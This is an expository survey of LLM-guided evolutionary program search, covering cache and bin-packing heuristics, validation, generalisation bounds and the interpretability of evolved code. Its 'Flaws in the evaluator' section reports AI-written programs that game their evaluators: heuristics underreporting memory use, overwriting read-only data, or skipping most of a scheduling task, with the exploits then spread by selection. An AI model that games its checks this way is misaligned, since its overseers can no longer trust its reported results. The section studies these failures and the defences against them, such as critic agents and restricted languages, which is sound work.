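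A specialist can still be the right choice when all future cases will come from one distribution. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) evolves specialists on purpose in three areas, including caches, which are small fast memories that hold copies of data likely to be needed again. A cache heuristic decides which object to evict when the cache is full. *VULCAN* tested 17 established heuristics on 106 recorded workloads, and none was the best on even half of them. If no rule suits every workload, searching for a new one for each workload could be worthwhile. Bin packing is different because BestFit does well almost everywhere. Sim and colleagues point out that a FunSearch run costs an estimated $800 to $1,400, which the gain on one narrow class of instances has to justify.

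### Flaws in the evaluator

Before building their own system, Dwivedula and colleagues ran an ordinary evolutionary search for cache heuristics. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote fifty heuristics, and a cache simulator scored each one on ten workloads. A heuristic may store data about each object, such as its access count, but must report the size of this data so that the simulator can count it against the cache's capacity. The evolved heuristics reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The paper's main text describes this underreporting in several heuristics, including the best one, and the appendix in all fifty.

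Underreporting the size of the notes raises the score because the simulator then lets the cache hold too many objects. A cache of one million bytes has room for about 7,140 objects if each takes up 100 bytes plus 40 bytes of notes. If the heuristic reports only 16 bytes of notes per object, the simulator admits about 8,620. The cache then holds 21% more objects than it should and finds the requested object more often, whatever the quality of the eviction rule. Testing on new workloads would not reveal this, because the same error would occur there. The researchers found it by reading the code. After they corrected the reports by hand, the best heuristic still beat the simple rule of evicting the oldest object by 1.2% to 13.66%, about as much as several hand-made heuristics do.

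They repeated the experiment with Claude Code, an agent that could inspect the simulator's code and run its own tests. None of its ten heuristics under-reported memory, but several overwrote data that they were only supposed to read. One contained a memory error in a function that the evaluator never called, so no score could have revealed it.

Other evaluators have had similar gaps. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares search methods on a task in which a program has to order 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checked that the schedule contained no duplicates but not that it contained every transaction. The top program scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 100 scored 4,386. The search method that produced the top program found this trick in only two of its forty runs. A larger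 search is therefore more likely to find a flaw in the evaluator as well as a good program, and a single program that exploits the flaw can outscore every valid one.

Selection then spreads the flaw. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that the 69 highest-scoring programs in the worst run on the same task all used one exploit. Three of the study's five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the programs choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep, but the evaluator did not check that they kept the permitted number. The researchers added the check and remeasured the affected programs.

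Bäuerle and colleagues describe an AI critic that looked for such gaps by reviewing the mathematicians' evaluators before each AlphaEvolve experiment. It caught many common mistakes, but exploits remained common. One program, for example, defined a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. In the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent checks programs during the search. It reads each program that passes the evaluator and judges whether it solves the problem. The search does not use rejected programs as parents, which limits the spread of exploits that the second agent recognises.

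In response, Dwivedula and colleagues built Vulcan, a system that gives the model less to tamper with. The model writes only a function that ranks choices or calculates a value, and human-written code keeps all the records, including records of memory use. The function must be in a small language without unbounded loops or direct access to memory, so it cannot run forever or corrupt other data. On some workloads, the resulting cache heuristics had half the miss rate of established ones, where a miss is a request for an object that the cache no longer holds.

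A restriction that is too tight removes the benefit. In another experiment, a standard rule picked eight objects and the evolved function could only choose among them. When the standard rule was to evict the least recently used object, the best evolved function reduced misses by 0.05% to 7.76% compared with evicting the oldest object. The standard rule alone reduced them by 0.04% to 7.53%.

### Choosing the final program on validation cases

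Many systems return the program with the best training score. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) tested choosing the program on separate cases instead. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrite constraint models of eight problems to make them faster to solve. A constraint model describes a problem, such as assigning aircraft to flights, as a set of rules that any solution must satisfy, and a general-purpose solver then looks for a solution. Two correct models of the same problem can take very different times to solve.

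Each problem had 8 training cases, 8 validation cases and 16 test cases. During a run of 100 rewrites, the system saved each correct model that ran faster in total on the training cases than any before it. It then ran the saved models and the original on the validation cases and returned the fastest. Validating only these models, instead of every candidate from the search, limits how much a lucky validation score can affect the choice.

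The researchers made 240 runs, with ten search strategies and three repetitions per problem. In 144 runs, the returned model was faster than the original on the test cases. In 67, no rewritten model beat the original on the validation cases, so the system returned the original. The other 29 runs returned a model that was faster on the validation cases but not on the test cases. These were about one in six of the rewritten models that passed validation. For every strategy, however, choosing the model on validation cases gave a larger average speedup on the test cases than choosing the model that was fastest on the training cases. The average speedups with validation ranged from 1.55 to 2.26 times.

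For one problem, many rewritten models ran fast on the small training cases but timed out on the larger validation cases, so the system fell back on the original model. A search that selected programs by training time would have returned a slower one.

A specialist like c14 will pass validation if the validation cases have the same distribution as the training cases. Validation also can't reveal what the evaluator doesn't measure. The fastest model in the study ran 250.7 times as fast as the original on the test cases, helped by an extra rule that excludes some valid solutions. The evaluator checked only whether the returned answers were correct, and all of them were. It didn't check whether the rule could leave a solvable case without any solution.

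### Evolving harder cases

Another remedy is to change the training cases during the search. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, present ASRO, which evolves two kinds of program against each other. Solvers are heuristics, and generators produce instances that are meant to be hard for them. For a solver $s$ and a generator $g$, let $U(s,g)$ be the solver's average gap, the percentage by which its result is worse than a reference solution. ASRO keeps a pool of each kind and finds the weights $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_g$ that solve

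$$\min_{\sigma_s}\max_{\sigma_g}\; \mathrm{E}_{s\sim\sigma_s,\,g\sim\sigma_g}\,[U(s,g)].$$

These are the weights with which each side does as well as it can against the best reply of the other. Take two solvers and two generators with these gaps:

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2% | 10% |
| Solver B | 6% | 4% |

The best mixture for the generators is 60% of instances from generator 1 and 40% from generator 2, because both solvers then have an average gap of 5.2%. ASRO evolves a new solver on that mixture, and a gap below 5.2% reveals a weakness in the current pair of generators. It also evolves a new generator against the best mixture of solvers, adds both programs to the pools and repeats, for eight rounds in the main experiments. Old programs stay in the pools, so a new solver that does poorly on instances from earlier generators can still be penalized.

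Ke and colleagues compared ASRO with EoH using the same method of rewriting programs. EoH trained on a fixed Weibull distribution, and ASRO also took a small share of its training instances from it. The gaps on bin packing were:

| Test set | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Falkenauer U | 5.00% | 4.53% |
| Falkenauer T | 12.11% | 7.11% |
| Hard28, random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
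| Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |

BestFit and FirstFit also had a gap of 40.02% on the last test set, so EoH did not improve on them there. One of ASRO's generators produced sequences that seem easy to pack at first but later leave many unusable spaces. The solver that evolved in response gave up some tight fits early on to keep more options open. ASRO also improved on the Weibull items, so on these tests its wider range did not reduce its performance on the original distribution.

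Each round of ASRO takes extra computation, but Ke and colleagues found that it also beat EoH when both had the same running time. They tried two simpler remedies on the travelling salesperson problem. One trained EoH on a fixed mixture of city layouts, and the other evolved solvers and generators against only their latest opponents. Both helped, but less than ASRO.

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) lets heuristics specialise and keeps many of them. It sorts instances into a grid by features such as the distribution of distances between cities, and stores the best heuristic for each cell. It then picks two heuristics that do well in distant parts of the grid and evolves instances on which one beats the other. These instances fill new cells, for which the search evolves further specialists. At the end, MOSAIC uses validation instances to choose a small set of heuristics that complement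 one another. To solve a new problem, it runs every heuristic in the set and keeps the best solution.

With GPT-4o-mini and trips of 200 cities, four times as many as in training, the best of five MOSAIC heuristics had an average gap of 14.06%, against 15.28% for the strongest competing method. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the stored instances fixed instead of evolving them, the average gap over several tests rose from 9.57% to 10.24%, an increase of 7%. Replacing the grid with a single population of 20 heuristics increased the gap by 37%. So most of MOSAIC's advantage does not come from evolving harder instances.

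Keeping several heuristics reduces transparency, since a reader has to understand five programs and where each does well. It also works only if there is time to compare complete solutions, which online bin packing does not allow.

### Single runs and simple baselines

Even when a program's improvement holds up on new cases, evolution may have contributed little to it. Any method that produces a thousand programs and keeps the best will sometimes find a good one. Gideoni and colleagues therefore compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods. One sends the same prompt to the model many times and keeps the best program. The other generates programs in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Neither method uses scores to choose parent programs.

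With a budget of $20 per problem for each method, repeated prompting matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the batch method did so on six. Both methods beat it on eight of ten programming tasks that call for heuristics. The prompt sometimes mattered more than the search. ShinkaEvolve reached the best published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. When systems use different prompts, differences in their results may therefore come from the hints.

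Researchers also often judge a method by a single run. Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, forty times each, with 200 rewrites per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, EvoX did worst of the three in an average run, but its best run beat the best runs of the other two. The ranking changed in a similar way on most of the other tasks.

The best of forty runs will usually score higher than a single run, but its score is not always misleading. If scores are noisy, part of the increase is selection luck, as in the example of the 1,000 heuristics. In a task like circle packing, the evaluator measures the packing exactly, so a packing found by luck is as good as any other. The number of runs then matters only for judging the method.

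*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* gives every method the same budget of model tokens and removes programs that exploit the evaluator. Under these conditions, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. This problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. Repeated small improvements to a good program kept helping there, whereas independently sampled programs were almost as good on the other tasks.

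The results are also mixed in the study of constraint models by Michailidis and colleagues. Independent sampling came third among the ten strategies, with an average speedup of 1.99 times, compared with 2.26 for the best. It typically found its last improvement after 26 of the 100 rewrites, while the other strategies kept improving until between the 48th and the 78th. It was also the most expensive, at $0.17 per run compared with $0.12 for the best strategy, because the model had to generate the same ideas again for every sample.

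## Does simpler code generalise better?

There are far fewer short programs than long ones, so a search restricted to short programs has fewer chances to find one that fits the training cases by luck. This is the main theoretical reason to expect simpler code to overfit less. The argument covers only lucky fits, so it does not rule out the specialisation that makes c14 fail on other item sizes.

### The Occam bound

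The exact version of this argument is the Occam bound, which takes its name from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Suppose that a program's loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its training error is its average loss on $n$ training cases, which are independent draws from some distribution. Its true error is its average loss over the whole distribution. If $L$ is the length of the program's description in bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every program satisfies

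$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For a single program chosen before anyone sees the cases, the chance that its training error falls more than $t$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The proof then gives each program a share, $\delta\,2^{-L}$, of the total allowed chance of failure. If no description is the beginning of another, the values of $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so the shares add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to a program's share and solving for $t$ gives the square root. Because the shares cover all programs, the bound applies to whichever one a search picks, however many it tries. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) derives a similar bound in this way. For programs with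 no training errors, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves a version in which the added term is $(L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term has these values:

| Description | 1,000 training cases | 10,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 624 bits (the remainder function, at 8 bits per character) | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.19 |
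| 96,000 bits (400 lines of 30 characters) | above 1 | above 1 |

No error can exceed 1, so a term above 1 guarantees nothing. Many searches also use far fewer cases than this. Michailidis and colleagues used eight for each problem, which would make the term 0.43 even for a program that took no bits to describe.

The bound is only an upper limit, and a long program's true error can be far below it. Adding 100 lines of idle code makes $L$ much larger but leaves every output the same, so the true error cannot change. The bound for the shortest program with that behaviour also applies to all its padded copies. Such bloat makes code harder to read but does not cause overfitting.

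A program can generalise without being the shortest one possible. *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (2021) studies systems that write programs from examples. Such a system has a generalisation guarantee if its programs are at most polynomially larger than the target program, for instance no larger than the square of the target's size. Always picking the smallest program that fits the examples meets this condition, but picking at random among all the programs that fit does not.

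### A language model as a prior over programs

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) allows the length $L$ to come from any compression method in which no description is the beginning of another, so it does not have to be a count of characters. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that any probability distribution defines a code in which an item with probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits, so probabilities can also give the length. A prior is a distribution over programs fixed before seeing the data. A language model can supply one, because it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole program.

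Long code in a familiar form may then count as simple. Suppose a 100-token routine follows such a common pattern that the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The routine takes about 15 bits. A 20-token formula with unusual constants, at a probability of 1/8 per token, takes 60 bits. With 1,000 training cases, the added term is 0.08 for the long routine and 0.15 for the short formula.

Researchers first used this idea for prompts. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) used a language model as the prior, so that prompts which fit the training data and are likely under the model get the tightest guarantees. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that, because there are so many possible prompts, a prior with no information about which are plausible can make the bound useless on small datasets.

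Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, apply the same reasoning to programs and check how good the prior is. They had six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, write candidate programs for 1,114 Python functions, given a few inputs and outputs of each. They then grouped the candidates by behaviour, since two different texts can compute the same function. For every model, the most probable group was correct far less often than its probability implied. The Occam bound still holds despite this overconfidence, because it applies to any prior fixed in advance. But a program's high probability under a model is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

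### Why the prior has to come first

The bound holds only if the prior is chosen before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone could write a program that stores the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no training cases and guesses on all others, then pick a prior that gives this program a probability of 1. Its description would take 0 bits and its training error would be 0, so the bound would put its true error below 0.04, even though its error on new cases would be about 0.5.

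LLM-driven program evolution breaks the condition in a less obvious way. A typical prompt, like the one described in *AgenticEvolve* (2026), contains parent programs and scores that both depend on the training cases. Given that prompt, a child that copies a 400-line parent and changes one number may take only a few bits to describe. Those bits leave out everything in the parent that selection has already fitted to the training cases.

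One fix is to calculate the final program's probability under a prompt that contains only the task description. This gives a valid prior, provided that the language model's own training data did not include the training cases, which is hard to confirm for public benchmarks. The drawback is that $L$ becomes much larger.

Another repair is to count how much information the search takes from the training cases. Suppose a search with one parent makes 100 rewrites and the model sees no scores or error messages. If a random seed fixed in advance determines everything else, the training cases affect the final program only through 100 decisions to keep the parent or the child. The search can then end in at most $2^{100}$ different programs, so 100 bits identify the result even if it is hundreds of lines long. With 1,000 training cases, the added term is 0.19. Showing the model exact scores adds bits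 at every step. For a million rewrites, as in FunSearch, this method would need millions of training cases to give a useful guarantee.

### Rules recovered from 200 examples

Keeping some of the data away from the model is simpler. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this on 13 tasks in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the program with the lowest error on the available data.) Each task required a program to answer a yes-or-no question about a string, usually of 100 digits, and had 200 labelled examples. GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model that could run code, received 100 of the examples and wrote up to five programs. The researchers kept the program with the lowest error on the 100 examples the model never saw, and tested it on 10,000 new strings.

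On ten of the tasks, the chosen program answered every test string correctly. Accuracy was 96.9% on a task about graphs and 80.6% on deciding whether a number plus 47 is prime. On a task based on SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random, accuracy was 50.1%, which is chance level.

One of the ten solved tasks shows why 200 examples can be enough. The answer depends on whether a string of 100 bits has an odd number of ones at ten hidden positions. There are about $2^{44}$ ways to choose ten positions. Any wrong choice gives the wrong answer on half of all strings, so it has about a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of fitting 100 examples, and almost certainly only the right choice fits them all. A short rule can overfit as badly as a long one if there are too few examples to rule out the alternatives. With ten examples, about $2^{34}$ choices, or 17 billion, would fit. When Singhal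 and colleagues supplied only ten examples of this task, the resulting program fitted all of them but was right on 49.3% of the test strings.

The researchers also calculated a bound based on text length for three of the tasks. With 200 examples, the bound guaranteed nothing, although the programs for all three were perfect.

Familiarity seems to have mattered more than program length. In one recorded run on the ordinary primality task, the model arrived at the Miller–Rabin test, a textbook method. Adding 47 to the input before testing it makes such a program only a few characters longer, yet accuracy dropped from 100% to 80.6%. Prior knowledge was not enough by itself, though, since the same model solved only one of the 13 tasks perfectly when it could not run code.

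Favouring small programs did not make up for a weaker search method. Singhal and colleagues also ran classical genetic programming, subtracting a small penalty for program size from each score. Its accuracy was between 47% and 54% on 12 tasks and 87.1% on the remaining task, recognising palindromes. The experiment cannot show whether brevity helped the language model, because the researchers asked for a "concise" function in their prompt and used similar wording in all five variants they tried.

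### Shorter programs that predicted behaviour better

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for short code. Its system, ROTE, observes an agent and has a language model write 30 Python programs that might explain the agent's actions. ROTE weights each program by its probability under the model and by how well it reproduces the observed actions, then uses the weighted programs to predict what the agent will do next.

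In one setting, agents on a grid followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls. After 20 steps, ROTE predicted the next ten or so actions with 52% accuracy, against 34% for the best language model that predicted the actions directly. When people acted out the scripts, the figures were 33% and 18%. In a household simulator where a language model ran the agents, ROTE predicted the next action 54% of the time, against 33%.

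Jha and colleagues then varied the number of candidate programs and compared average program length with accuracy. Shorter average length was associated with better predictions for all three kinds of agent. They consider this notable because their measure of how well a program fits the actions does not include length. However, length does affect the weights, because the prior multiplies in another probability for every extra token, which lowers a longer program's weight. The prompt also asked for concise code. Each point in the comparison is an average for one number of candidates, so the comparison does not show that shorter programs within a set predicted better than longer ones. The scripts were also simple routines, which short programs can match closely.

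ROTE's prior also depends on the data, since the model is given the observed actions before it writes the programs. The same actions therefore count twice, once in the prior and once in the fit. ROTE can still predict well, but the Occam bound does not apply to it.

### Where longer programs did better

Complex programs often have higher training scores, as van Stein and colleagues found on two of their three tasks. This does not show whether the programs have overfitted, because an overfitted program also has a high training score.

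The long packing heuristic c12 generalised better to new cases than the compact c14. Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* that evolved detectors of false claims with 10 to 30 features also did better on new cases than detectors with at most three. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because the two packing heuristics evolved on different kinds of items and different language models wrote the two groups of detectors.

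In *EVIL* (2026), which evolves prediction rules for event sequences and time series, extra code brought no visible overfitting and no useful improvement. Extending a run from 100 to 800 iterations produced a program of roughly 400 lines that did slightly better on the validation cases but not noticeably better on the test cases.

These results are consistent with the Occam bound, which can favour the longer program. With 1,000 training cases, the bound guarantees a true error of at most 0.39 for a 100-bit program with a training error of 0.20, and at most 0.34 for a 300-bit program with a training error of 0.02. The bound favours the shorter program only when the longer one's reduction in training error is too small to offset its extra length.

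A program's length predicts its performance on new cases only if its training score and the number of training cases are also known. Between two programs with the same training score, the shorter one is the safer choice if both are equally familiar in form. None of these studies compares such pairs directly, so this advice is based mostly on theory. Testing on new cases removes the need to guess. If a program is final before 1,000 new cases are drawn from the same distribution, then with 95% probability its true error is at most 0.04 above its error on those cases, regardless of its length.

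## Why can readable code still be hard to explain?

Testing a program on new cases shows how well it performs, but explaining why requires understanding the code. Herrmann and Pallez tried to understand three evolved bin-packing heuristics: c12, c14 and the best heuristic from EoH. They judged interpretability by whether someone who read the code would have predicted that it beats BestFit.

### c12: ten conditions and two thresholds

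c12 evolved on whole-number item sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and on bins with a capacity of 150. It scores each bin by the space that would be left after adding the item.

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

If several bins tie for the highest score, the item goes into the earliest one.

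An empty bin is always available. Since no item is larger than 100, an empty bin would have at least 50 units left, so it scores 0.99. A bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left scores lower, so c12 never chooses one, and the differences among these bins' scores, which range from 0.9 to 0.98, have no effect. Six of the code's ten conditions deal with this range, and deleting five of them would change nothing.

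That leaves two thresholds, 7 and 21. If the item would leave at most 7 units in some bin, c12 puts it in one of the tightest bins. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when the open bins have 60 and 80 units free. BestFit chooses the bin with 60 and leaves a gap of 10, which no later item can fill. c12 chooses the bin with 80 and leaves 30.

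Herrmann and Pallez expressed this as a simpler rule, which applies BestFit to the bins that would have less than 7 units left and, if there are none, FirstFit to those that would have more than 21 left. On 1,000 sequences of 500 items, the simple rule used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and never differed by more than one bin. Both beat BestFit by about 2% on average.

The likely reason is the minimum item size. A bin with less than 20 units left can't take another item, so it is closed. c12 closes a bin only when little space is wasted, and keeps the others open for a better fit. This helps only if enough items follow, and BestFit did better on average in sequences of fewer than 90 items.

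Someone who knows the item sizes can work out most of this from the list of scores, and Herrmann and Pallez found c12 relatively easy to interpret. They found c14 much harder, although its cyclomatic complexity is lower. The scoring function in c12 has ten conditions and therefore a complexity of 11, while the one in c14 has no branches and a complexity of 1.

### c14, line by line

FunSearch evolved c14 on five sequences of 5,000 items, with sizes from a Weibull distribution and a bin capacity of 100. Sim and colleagues reprint the code, which in condensed form is:

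```python
def priority_c14(item, bins):
    c = max(bins)                                 # line 1
    score = ((bins - c)**2 / item                 # line 2
             + bins**2 / item**2 + bins**2 / item**3)
    score[bins > item] = -score[bins > item]      # line 3
    score[1:] -= score[:-1]                       # line 4
    return score
```

Here `bins` lists the free space in each bin. Line 1 finds the largest value, which is the full capacity as long as at least one bin is empty.

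Line 2 gives each bin a number. For an item of size $s$, a bin with free space $b$ and a capacity of $c$, it simplifies to

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + \frac{(s+1)\,b^2}{s^3}.$$

The first term is large for a nearly full bin and zero for an empty one. The second term grows with the free space but has much less effect, so $f$ falls as a bin gets emptier. $f$ rises again slightly only when the bin is almost empty (from $b = 95$ for an item of size 20).

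Line 3 reverses the sign of every bin's score, except for a bin that the item would fill exactly. An exact fit keeps its positive score, while all other bins have negative scores, with the empty bins closest to zero. If the code stopped here, c14 would use an exact fit when there was one and otherwise open a new bin for nearly every item.

Line 4 is therefore what lets c14 add items to partly filled bins. For every bin after the first in the list, it subtracts the previous bin's score from that bin's score. For example, an item has size 20, three bins have 45, 60 and 100 units free, and the third bin is empty. For the bin with 45 units free, line 2 gives 3025/20 + 2025/400 + 2025/8000 = 156.57.

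| Free space, in list order | After line 2 | After line 3 | After line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 156.57 | −156.57 | −156.57 |
| 60 | 89.45 | −89.45 | **67.12** |
| 100 (empty) | 26.25 | −26.25 | 63.20 |

The bin with 60 units wins. With the first two bins swapped, the same item goes elsewhere:

| Free space, in list order | After line 2 | After line 3 | After line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 89.45 | −89.45 | −89.45 |
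| 45 | 156.57 | −156.57 | −67.12 |
| 100 (empty) | 26.25 | −26.25 | **130.32** |

c14 now opens the empty bin, although neither the item nor any bin has changed. Subtracting a negative score adds to the result, so a bin gains from coming after a fairly full one. A bin's position in the list has no bearing on how well an item fits into it, so there is no obvious packing reason for this. Every step is easy to calculate, but Herrmann and Pallez consider line 4 the point at which reading the code stops being enough to interpret it.

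### A threshold that is not in the code

From then on, they treated c14 as an unknown mechanism and experimented with it. After line 4, a bin scores well if it is fairly empty or if the bin before it is fairly full. The preference for empty bins resembles WorstFit, so they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each of its choices with WorstFit's.

When neither c14 nor WorstFit opened a new bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when an old one still had room for the item, which WorstFit never does. In most of those cases, putting the item in the bin WorstFit would have chosen would have left less than about 20 units of space there.

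This suggested the following summary of c14. If an item fits a bin exactly, the program uses that bin. Otherwise, it uses the emptiest partly filled bin, provided that more than about 20 units of space would be left. If no bin qualifies, it opens a new one. Neither 20 nor 21 appears in the code. Finding this threshold took expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments, and the paper describes only the successful ones.

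The summary is also only approximate, as Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge. In both orders of the example above, it selects the bin with 60 units free, because that is the emptiest partly filled bin and would have 40 units left. c14 makes the same choice in one order but opens a new bin in the other. The summary describes c14's general behaviour, but predicting a particular choice still requires the full calculation.

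It does explain where the advantage over BestFit comes from. Like c12, c14 avoids closing bins with medium-sized gaps, which helps when small items are rare and the sequence is long. Earlier measurements by Liu and colleagues support the claim about sequence length. On Weibull items, FunSearch's heuristic used 3.78% more bins than the theoretical minimum for 1,000 items but only 0.33% more for 10,000. BestFit improved much less, from 4.87% to 4.09%.

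### The formula from EoH

EoH evolved its heuristic on the same five sequences as c14. Let $d = b - s$ be the space that the item would leave in a bin. Without a constant that the heuristic adds to every bin, the score simplifies to

$$f_{\text{EoH}}(s,b) = \frac{b}{e^{2d}+0.7\,e^{d}} + \frac{s\sqrt{d}}{b},$$

plus a bonus of 0.5 if the free space is more than four times the size of the item. The score depends only on the item and the bin itself, so the order of the bins matters only in a tie. Herrmann and Pallez rate the heuristic as less opaque than c14 but still largely hard to explain, especially the bonus.

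The first term is tiny unless the fit is almost exact. With a capacity of 100 and an item of size 30, the scores are:

| Free space | Space left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 17.65 |
| 31 | 1 | 4.30 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.92 |
| 60 | 30 | 2.74 |
| 100 (empty) | 70 | 2.51 |

Bins that would have 0 or 1 units left score highest. Those that would have 2 to 12 units left score lower than an empty bin, and those that would have 13 or more left score higher. c12 and c14 show the same pattern, and again neither limit appears in the code. The upper limit also changes with item size, from 13 units for size 30 to 27 for size 40. For an item of size 20, the bonus gives an empty bin a score of 2.29, which is higher than that of any partly filled bin unless the fit is nearly exact or more than 80 units are free. So even this short formula needs a separate analysis for each range of item sizes.

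Such formulas existed before language models. Herrmann and Pallez compare c14 with a rule for ordering parallel computing jobs that researchers obtained by machine learning in 2017. The rule ranks a job by $\log_{10}(r)\cdot n + 870\log_{10}(s)$, where $r$ is its release time, $n$ the number of machines it needs and $s$ its size. A reader can see that large jobs wait, but not why the factor is 870.

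### Simpler rules with two parameters

Herrmann and Pallez turned the common pattern into a family of rules with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$. (This $b$ is a threshold and not the free space in the formulas above.)

1. If some bin would keep at most $a$ units, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, choose among the partly filled bins that would keep at least $b$ units, using FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
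3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They tried many pairs of thresholds on each distribution and compared the best with the evolved heuristics over 1,000 sequences.

| Item sizes | Method in step 2 | $a$ | $b$ | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% over c12, 2.71% over BestFit |
| Weibull, as for c14 | WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH's heuristic, 3.39% over BestFit |

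The simple rule beats c14 by only a small margin, but matching c14 would have been enough to show that the complicated formula is unnecessary. Many neighbouring pairs of thresholds did about as well, so the exact values matter little. The rule is also easier to explain as a result, because nobody has to justify why $b$ is 21 and not 22.

The comparison is limited because the researchers chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, and they note that a rule with fixed thresholds is as specialised as c12 or c14. Retuning is quick, though, since all their experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop. The rules also do badly when items are small or few. They can use up to $c/(c-b)$ times the minimum number of bins, or about 27% more for a capacity of 100 and a $b$ of 21.

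Herrmann and Pallez also knew that BestFit could be beaten on these items, which they concede probably helped them. They had found no earlier research on packing items from these distributions, so without FunSearch they might never have looked for a better rule. They accept that their work resembles the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had in mind, in which a search produces a program and people examine it for ideas. But they argue that the useful patterns were not explicit in the evolved code and that they found them only by studying its behaviour. This is convincing for c14 and EoH's heuristic, but less so for c12, where the conditions contain both 7 and 21 and a reader only has to notice that the numbers between them have no effect.

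### A program that mathematicians "decompiled"

In at least one case, mathematicians got a new theorem from evolved code. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, studied permutations, which are reorderings of $n$ objects. Any two permutations have a *d-invariant*, a whole number that a computer can calculate quickly, and the researchers wanted pairs with the largest possible d-invariant. Their best construction by hand gave a d-invariant of $2n-4$ for even $n$ and $2n-5$ for odd $n$.

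They first used FunSearch, with a cheap model and a prompt that asked for short code. One run, scored only on $n = 11$, produced a program that reached 17 for that size but only 13 for $n = 13$. The program started a sequence of numbers at `n//3` ($n$ divided by 3, rounded down). A second run continued from this program, scored on $n = 13$, and reached 21 after changing the expression to `n//4`.

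Both expressions equal 3 for the value of $n$ on which they evolved. When the mathematicians tried other starting points by hand, 3 worked best for every $n$ they tested and always gave $2n-5$. Someone who read only one of these programs might have looked for a reason to use a third or a quarter of $n$ and found none.

They then moved to AlphaEvolve and scored each program on its average result for all $n$ from 10 to 50, so that a trick for a single size would not score well. They also changed the prompt to request a general construction instead of short code. After a night and about 3,000 to 5,000 programs, AlphaEvolve had found one whose results grew faster than any multiple of $n$.

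Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls that he and his co-authors had a program that worked, but they didn't know why. The program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It contained a general-purpose optimisation routine that they believe almost never ran, and it searched through a large class of constructions but always ended up with the same one. They needed several days to "decompile" the program into something meaningful to people.

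The part that mattered can be described briefly when $n$ is a power of 2. If the objects are numbered from 0 in binary, one permutation reverses the digits of each number, and the other reverses them and also swaps every 0 and 1. With eight objects, the first sends 3 (011) to 6 (110), and the second sends 3 to 1 (001). For $n = 2^m$, this pair has a d-invariant of $m2^{m-1}$, which is 192 for 64 objects, compared with 124 for the earlier construction.

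Ellenberg and colleagues then proved that the construction works for every power of 2, $2^m$. They also showed that the permutations between the two permutations, in a standard ordering called the Bruhat order, form a hypercube, which is a cube generalised to $m2^{m-1}$ dimensions. This dimension is within a constant factor of the largest possible.

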